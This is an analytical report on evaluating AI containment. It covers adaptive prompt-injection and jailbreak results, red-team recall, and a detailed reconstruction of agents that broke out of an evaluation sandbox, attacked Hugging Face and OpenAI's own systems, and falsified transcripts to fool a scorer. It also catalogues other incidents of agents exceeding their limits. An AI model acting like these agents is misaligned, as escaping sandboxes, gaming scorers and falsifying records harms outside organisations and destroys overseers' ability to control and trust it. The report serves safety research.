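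The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, which proves that each contained a weakness. An automated adaptive search found a weakness in 69% of these scenarios, and the fixed attacks found none.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks bypassed each of eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) extended the comparison to newer models, testing seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The table shows some attack success rates from *BrowseSafe++* and from Nasr and colleagues.

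| Study | Defence or agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

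The *BrowseSafe++* columns don't fully meet the condition of conceptual coherence, because the fixed attack was tried once on each task while the adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts. The fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in an average of 0.49% of attempts, so repeating it 64 times per task would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks. Adaptation must therefore explain much of the rise to 65%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a maximum of 73%, so repetition alone could in principle account for the whole increase.

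Attacks that make an agent change something in an application, rather than only alter its answer, are the closest to a containment failure. Adaptive attacks of this kind succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

Red-team results also depend on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round campaigns in which the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A red team that stopped after 200 rounds would have missed these failures.

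Re-tests can miss weaknesses too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged each defence's worst result on one small model, and found attack success rates of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had earlier reached 96% against MetaSecAlign. The models and scenarios may have differed, but MetaSecAlign would have looked much stronger if the 2026 paper had been the only re-test.

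Defences outside the model have done better, which is encouraging for containment because a sandbox is also outside the model. In the 500-round campaigns, a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds would be 1 in 5,000. But if every campaign ran its full length, there were only 30 campaigns, and the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is about 10%.

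*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another defence outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while an adaptive attack against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack, so a strong one should succeed at least as often. The lower rate suggests that this adaptive attack was weaker, which makes the result less reassuring. The paper calls its comparison with defences inside the model suggestive, not conclusive.

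### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

When skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, the time or money they need is more informative than whether they succeed. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

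Resistance to jailbreaks has improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. By May 2026, his team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

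The cost of defeating safeguards also differs between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions. Testers defeated the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not defeat those on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Given AISI's record, this suggests that defeating the latter two models' safeguards would have taken more than the testers spent.

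All these figures concern misuse, in which a person tries to get harmful help from a model. Containment can fail without a malicious user, as it did when agents exceeded their limits in the cyber evaluation behind AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model that refuses every question about pathogens could still use a password it finds in a folder, so a forty-fold increase in the effort needed for a biological jailbreak is no evidence about whether a sandbox will contain an agent.

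Prompt injection falls between the two, since an outsider's text can cause an agent to exceed its permissions. Attack success rates are relevant to containment, but they don't measure how often an agent would exceed its permissions when nobody was attacking it. Finding that out requires separate tests of the sandbox, the agent's permissions and the monitor. In March 2026, AISI released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents, but that defeating the monitors would have been very hard for the models of that time.

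### Planting faults to measure the search

A developer can estimate a red team's recall by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system, without telling the team what they are, and counting how many it finds. Suppose the billing company plants 20 weaknesses in a copy of its sandbox, and the team finds 12 of them along with nine genuine ones. Its estimated recall is 60%, so there were probably about 9/0.6 = 15 genuine weaknesses, six of which the team missed. Because only 20 weaknesses were planted, the true recall could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of genuine weaknesses between 11 and 25.

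Planted faults are most useful when the team finds no genuine ones. If it finds all 20 planted faults and nothing else, its recall is at least 86% at the usual 5% level. With q1 at 86% and q0 at zero, this result gives 2.8 bits of evidence, enough to lower the probability of a genuine way out from 50% to about 12%. If the team finds only two of the 20 and nothing else, its recall is about 10%, and the probability falls only to 47%. A developer could publish these counts without revealing anything about the faults.

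The estimate is too high if the planted faults are easier to find than genuine ones, as with synthetic attacks on a monitor. A November 2026 case study by AISI found that how testers select attacks can make monitor evaluations misleading. Zero Energy avoided this problem because, unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted route. But because nobody knew whether a route existed, Sol's failures would have been impossible to interpret if Astra had not succeeded.

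Testing a red team on real faults that the developer has already fixed is a good compromise. The billing company could restore an old version of its sandbox and see whether a new red team finds the faults that earlier teams or real incidents exposed. These faults are realistic, but they leave out the kinds that nobody has found. The red team also mustn't have read about them, and if it is an AI model, its training data may include them.

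Researchers can plant faults in models as well as in sandboxes. In an auditing game, investigators look for a problem that others have planted. AISI has used one to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. A model trained to sandbag may behave differently from one that learned to sandbag without its developers intending it, so a method may not detect the same share of sandbagging in an ordinary model as it did in the game.

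## What was known and reported about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real failure with a full record. Testers seldom have such a record, which is why they plant faults. Hugging Face and OpenAI both kept logs, OpenAI stored its agents' transcripts, and outside researchers analysed about 1,300 of those transcripts. Readers can therefore compare what the agents did with what OpenAI noticed at the time and what the public learned.

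The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared server running Artifactory, a JFrog product. Agents used this server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The first three columns of the table mostly follow OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

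| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI staff or tools noticed | What the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents begin leaving one another messages on the package server. On May 26, some use it to reach the internet. | Around May 26, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. | No statement |
| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server. | A security tool raises an alert on June 27. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. | No statement |
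| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down. | Responders find the break-in, rebuild the server and inform JFrog. | No statement |
| July 7–10 | Evaluations resume. Agents reach the internet on July 8 and find working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. | No alert in OpenAI's account | No statement |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on July 13. | No alert in OpenAI's account | No statement |
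| July 16–17 | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI model. |
| July 19 | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems. | A security tool raises an alert, and staff begin stopping the runs. | No statement |
| July 20 | | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. | No statement |
| July 21 | | | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |
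| July 29 | | | OpenAI adds a seven-point update to its statement. Hugging Face's 23-page report is out. |
| August 26 | | | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports. |

OpenAI also gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, after the discovery of the incident in July and before August 26. Neither of the August reports gives the exact day.

OpenAI's report mentions no alert during the attack. The company began responding on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, when agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered an alert. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that OpenAI's server name had turned up in its own investigation. OpenAI could tell from the files alone that its agents held stolen credentials,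 but the match with Hugging Face's records tied the agents to the attack.

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### How the public account changed

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first public disclosure on July 16. In the passage Willison quotes, it attributed the attack to an agent system whose language model was "still not known". OpenAI identified the model five days later. In the title of its statement, OpenAI (2026) said the two companies were partnering to address a security incident during model evaluation, without making clear whose models had attacked whom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was clearer on social media, where he called it a significant security incident during evaluation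 of "our models", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's collaboration, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By July 25 he wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised a technical report the day before, without saying when it would be released, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing.

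By July 29 Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). That makes the report a less independent check than the logs behind it. Hugging Face's records are the best evidence of what reached its systems and when it shut the agents out, but they can't show how the agents left OpenAI's sandbox. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions, which is a minimum because it excludes any that investigators could not recover.

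OpenAI's July 29 update disclosed that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed in the Black Hat talk that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The talk added two months of precursors to what had looked like a break-in lasting a few days.

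OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarized the attack for the public on August 26, and the technical report described the earlier alerts and the extent of the damage. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two August reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these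 labels closely, and the two motives overlap. If the labels are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string that proves a successful break-in, but they wrongly expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a calculated answer. OpenAI did not run this check, so the benchmark would have counted the calculated string as a successful hack, even on an impossible task.

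### Why the warnings did not stop the evaluation

In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. Those agents had not yet attacked anyone's production systems. OpenAI's report doesn't say whom the team told or what they decided.

The June alert was more specific. A tool detected scanning within the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. They had identified the main elements of the July attack two weeks before it began. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One likely explanation is that a hacking evaluation sets off hacking alerts even when it works as intended, so staff would find an alert from ExploitGym less alarming than the same alert from an ordinary system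 such as payroll.

On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of the server. They took the server offline and blocked the flaw the agents had used, and the company reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. Evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI doesn't report any change to the agents or to the tasks that had given them a reason to attack the server.

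The repair held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6, but agents succeeded at 00:06 on July 8. Even if OpenAI had seen those three failures at the time, they would have been poor evidence that the repair worked, because by the calculation used earlier for clean records, three failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

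Information was also lost between responders and management. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6 neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. On the path from an event to a published count, the incident had already passed through the log, the monitor and a first human reader. The process failed at judging severity and escalating, where better monitoring software would not have helped much.

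OpenAI explains that this kind of agent behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. Its planned remedies include defined triggers for escalation, named teams for each response, clear authority to pause work, and a tool that can halt every run of a given evaluation. Presumably the company lacked adequate versions of these in June. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and is still reviewing how it handled them.

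The delay may also have changed the model, so that a training failure that looked harmless in May made a more serious one more likely in July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure became more common as training went on, and that some of this probing had earned reward. OpenAI thinks that similar experience with improvised communication made the message board a more obvious idea during the evaluation.

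The tasks were also a warning sign. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Checking in advance for tasks that nobody could solve would have taken little effort and shown which runs needed the closest watching.

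All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before July 6 and no message-board activity from the ten days before the rebuild. OpenAI told them that the new server started empty, though OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the old server's storage. The responders' decisions were outside the scope of the researchers' review.

### Six days at OpenAI

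Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They ended up making three visits, six days in all, and the extra visits changed the findings.

The researchers at first had about 80 transcripts, and soon about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this selection covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that about 30% of the messages about the attack could be traced this way. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had accessed the board.

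The researchers then traced 99 of a new sample of 100 messages to agents in their set, a few of them only probably. They conclude that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly generous, because the sample alone supports a lower limit of about 95%, but it is still much better evidence of coverage than most developers publish. The researchers did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified records. A report based on the draft they submitted on August 7 would have omitted it.

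According to the reconstruction, tens of thousands of agents were in separate sandboxes. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and 13. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of agents that attacked Hugging Face varies greatly depending on which agents are counted. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% took part. Among those on the message board, about 58% did. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% did. The last figure is the most informative for an operator deciding whether to let agents share a server.

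The agents' behaviour also strongly violated the assumption that runs are independent. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's machines.

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers often found agents acknowledging that what they were doing was unintended. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Developers therefore can't count on agents to report one another.

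### Falsified records and ground truth

Agents took a strong interest in their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, that agents had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. The search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher.

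The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. The share of entries that are false must be far smaller, because most of the transcripts are very long, often millions of tokens (word fragments), and the known false entries are brief. They don't undermine the general account of the attack, which evidence from the message board and Hugging Face also supports.

The researchers looked for agents manipulating their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none, and many agents openly described their plans for tampering. Transcripts are therefore still good evidence of what these agents were trying to do, but they can't establish what a computer actually did. For that, an investigator needs a record that the agent can't reach, such as a network log kept outside the sandbox or the access log of an affected third party.

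Write-once storage wouldn't solve this problem, because it only prevents later changes and these entries were false when first saved. The researchers also found that agents wanted to erase earlier entries, but saw no sign that any had succeeded by July 13. Agents had gained much more access to OpenAI's infrastructure by July 19, and nobody outside the company has checked the transcripts from that week.

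The search may have missed larger falsifications, since the best ones would be the hardest to find. Wijk and colleagues reply that a falsification that leaves no trace is far beyond the crude tests they saw, and that they would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality. The preparations for tampering are also visible in the transcripts. The argument is reasonable for agents that were still experimenting, but weaker for later models that start with better methods.

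OpenAI's report gives a different account. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but claims that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the researchers, or if the claim covers only training runs. OpenAI doesn't say whether either is the case, and it should, because its monitors depend on these records.

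### The terms of the inquiry and their effect

The researchers themselves disclosed most of the reasons to doubt that their inquiry was independent. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and proposed one of the seven questions, which asked whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. It could redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to 30, when the private report had used more than 100. It also commented on the emphasis and tone of the drafts, but the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

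METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

In reply, Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They candidly acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which passages were affected.

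The content of the researchers' report is the best evidence that OpenAI did not control their findings. They describe falsified records that OpenAI plays down in its own report, and they dispute the company's account of the motive. They also told OpenAI twice that its data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied more.

The limits on what the researchers could examine are a more serious weakness than the redactions. They could not examine how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI investigated properly, whether its planned fixes were adequate, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI's interest in a favourable answer is strongest on these questions, and the public has only the word of OpenAI and advisers it hired.

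The researchers would have faced two practical limits on any terms. OpenAI had locked away the internal research model, so they could not run it to see how it behaved under other conditions. Six days was also far too short for people to read all the material, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

Sol's mistakes included leaving a large amount of data out of one draft chart and failing to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that the result understates the agents' deception and overstates their teamwork. They found no deliberate lies by Sol but aren't confident that they would have caught any. A second reading by another developer's model would have been a useful check,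 if OpenAI had been willing to share unredacted transcripts with that model.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards that protect its products, and it claims in a heading of its technical report that they would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to test this, but they think the cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous hacking, would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

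That is probably true. The result is good news for customers, whose agents run with the classifiers on, but it doesn't show how to make a hacking evaluation safe. ExploitGym asks agents to exploit software flaws, so a classifier that flags dangerous outputs will also flag an agent that is doing the task honestly. OpenAI turned the classifiers off for this kind of test.

OpenAI also reran the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses in production, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x". The report attributes this to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex in another, calls the experiments preliminary, and gives no absolute rates. These matter because so many agents ran at once. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a break-in, which would mean about 20 break-ins. A hundredfold reduction would bring the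 average down to 0.2, but there would still be an 18% chance of at least one. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. (Better instructions might also make the others less willing to join, and OpenAI could measure that.)

Auto-review, the second model that checks an agent's riskier commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested. Flagging most dangerous actions may not be enough against agents this persistent. If a reviewer stops 80% of attempts and an agent can try ten independent variations, the agent has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Ending the run after the first serious flag would be far more effective than only refusing the command.

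OpenAI believes its new chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, and many described what they were doing in plain language. But a page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the evaluation, and nobody did so after the June 27 alert, even though responders had confirmed it was real. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for high-priority alerts had applied to that alert, responders would have had to stop the run. The new rule may therefore be more useful than the new monitor.

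The detection claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that alerted the security team to every ExploitGym run would have caught this attack too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. OpenAI could measure the rate by running the monitor on hacking evaluations in which agents stayed within their limits, and publish how often it raised an alarm.

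## Incident records across AI developers

The Hugging Face attack is one case at one company, so it can't show how often agents exceed their limits or whether other developers' agents do the same. Several organisations collect cases to look for a wider pattern, and METR keeps one of the more careful lists.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against a user's intention. METR first collected them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They come from three sources:

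- 18 from METR's own capability tests, on models the companies shared with it;
- 24 from public documents, most of them probably from real use, of which 21 are in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post;
- two that participating companies shared anonymously.

The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, as well as most of what METR saw in its own tests. METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the most interesting cases after a quick review.

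METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) grades each case on two four-tier scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing the approach least likely to get it caught. The tiers depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, and they range from staying within its task to resisting people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, although seven of them involve its own behavior.

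Neither scale measures damage. An agent that quietly takes a forbidden shortcut has knowingly overreached even if nobody is harmed, but an agent that deletes a customer's database by mistake has not.

In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion covers only incidents that someone caught, because METR could not have listed a case in which the agent had effectively erased the evidence. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring,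 according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

METR's catalogue has 21 public entries for Anthropic and three for OpenAI, but this difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents cause more trouble. METR could include a public case only if the developer had described it individually and in enough detail, so a passing mention of "a few sandbox escapes" adds no entries. In a hypothetical case, a company that had 30 failures and described 70% of them would contribute 21 entries, while one that had 300 failures and described 1% would contribute three.

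The same doubt applies to comparisons between Anthropic's models, since 13 of Anthropic's entries concern Mythos Preview and only one concerns Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have overreached more often, or Anthropic may have watched it more closely and written about it at greater length. The catalogue also doesn't rule out that Anthropic's agents are worse than other companies' agents. METR's own tests would allow a fairer comparison if METR published every case of cheating and the number of attempts for each developer.

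### Cases from 2026 and how long they took to surface

The best-documented cases besides the Hugging Face attack are three breaches by Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its old evaluations because of OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. In all three cases, the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

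In four runs, Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same domain name as its fictional target, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

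In June, an OpenAI agent looking up Australian health spending got around the access controls on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government site. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Investigators had found no evidence that it reached patient records.

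The table gives the dates for these and other cases. A dash marks a date that the published accounts cited here do not give.

| Case (2026) | Happened | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches by Claude models | From April | July 23–24, by Anthropic | July 30, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 18 | August, by OpenAI | September 23, by Australia's prime minister |
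| Meta agent reaches an outside system | – | By Meta | By September 20 |
| Fourth breach by a Claude model | – | – | September, by Anthropic |
| Google agent reaches an outside system | – | – | By September 24 |
| OpenAI agent leaves its sandbox during training and uses an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes, by OpenAI | By September 25, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents able to suppress monitoring alerts | – | By OpenAI | Early October, by OpenAI |
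| Claude model sends police a false tip | – | – | By October 12, in the press |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tries to upload a file from a sandbox | – | By Cohere, which was testing it | October, by Cohere |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website | October 20 | While it was happening, by Epoch AI | By November 16 |

The Medicare dates come from Asianet Newsable, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts Meta's case among five that the three companies had disclosed by then. JawaPos' *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Google had also disclosed one. The police tip is in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive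 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five developers. The suit also cites Claude's access to paywalled Georgia vote counts and an OpenAI agent's attempt on a university library in New Mexico. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions the Qwen case.

Where the dates are known, most of the delays were long. Anthropic's earliest breaches went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April they happened. After finding them, Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations it could reach and six to tell the public, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew.

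The Medicare case took 97 days to become public. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find the access, then another 10 to 40 to tell the Australian government, on September 10. The notice went to a public mailbox, according to JawaPos, citing The Guardian. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five more days to pass it to the national cyber security centre. Once OpenAI knew of the access, it could have shortened its part of the delay by weeks, whereas Anthropic could have saved only days.

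The September 20 escape shows that quick detection is possible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an unproven allegation in the state's lawsuit that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. That delay is four times the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for its highest-priority alerts.

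Victims do not reliably notice intrusions by AI agents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did notice, and it set up a decoy and a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy from about 40 agents, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which draws on a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Google was not running those agents, so its monitoring might never have recorded the case.

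The known delays are probably shorter than the typical delay, because they come only from incidents that have already been found. By mid-November, the longest delay anyone could have observed for a mid-June incident was five months. If a June breach takes a year to find, it will be recorded in 2027 and raise the average.

### What a count of incidents can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. After the Medicare case, no developer can argue that an agent with a harmless research task will always stop at an access control. An incident report can also explain how the failure came about, if it contains enough detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes into three groups:

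- system factors, such as training data or the standing instructions a developer gives the agent;
- contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives;
- cognitive errors, meaning failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Anthropic's report is detailed enough for this kind of analysis. The contextual factors included the open internet connection and a prompt that set no limits on where to look. The cognitive error was treating real systems as part of an exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then rejected the idea that it was real, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026.

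Comparing incidents can reveal a shared mechanism, which here seems to be agents persisting at tasks they cannot complete. Two of the Claude models attacked real companies after failing to reach their simulated targets. Trajectory Labs gave its agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. Even without knowing how common this is, developers can remove impossible tasks and tell agents when to stop.

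Public databases seldom contain what such an analysis needs. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, consists of a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event qualifies.

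The lists also differ in what they include. The OECD defines an incident by harm, such as damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and classes an event that could plausibly lead to harm as a hazard. METR's catalogue requires an agent to have knowingly acted against its user's intention, so it might exclude the research model that broke into a company but stopped when it realised its target was real. Most of the cheating METR found in its own tests harmed nobody, so it would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

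There is no agreed unit for counting incidents. Trajectory Labs' experiment could count as one incident, as about 40 agents or as 36,411 requests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Less than two months later, California's Attorney General said that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. These figures almost certainly measure different things, and cases under investigation may turn out to be false alarms.

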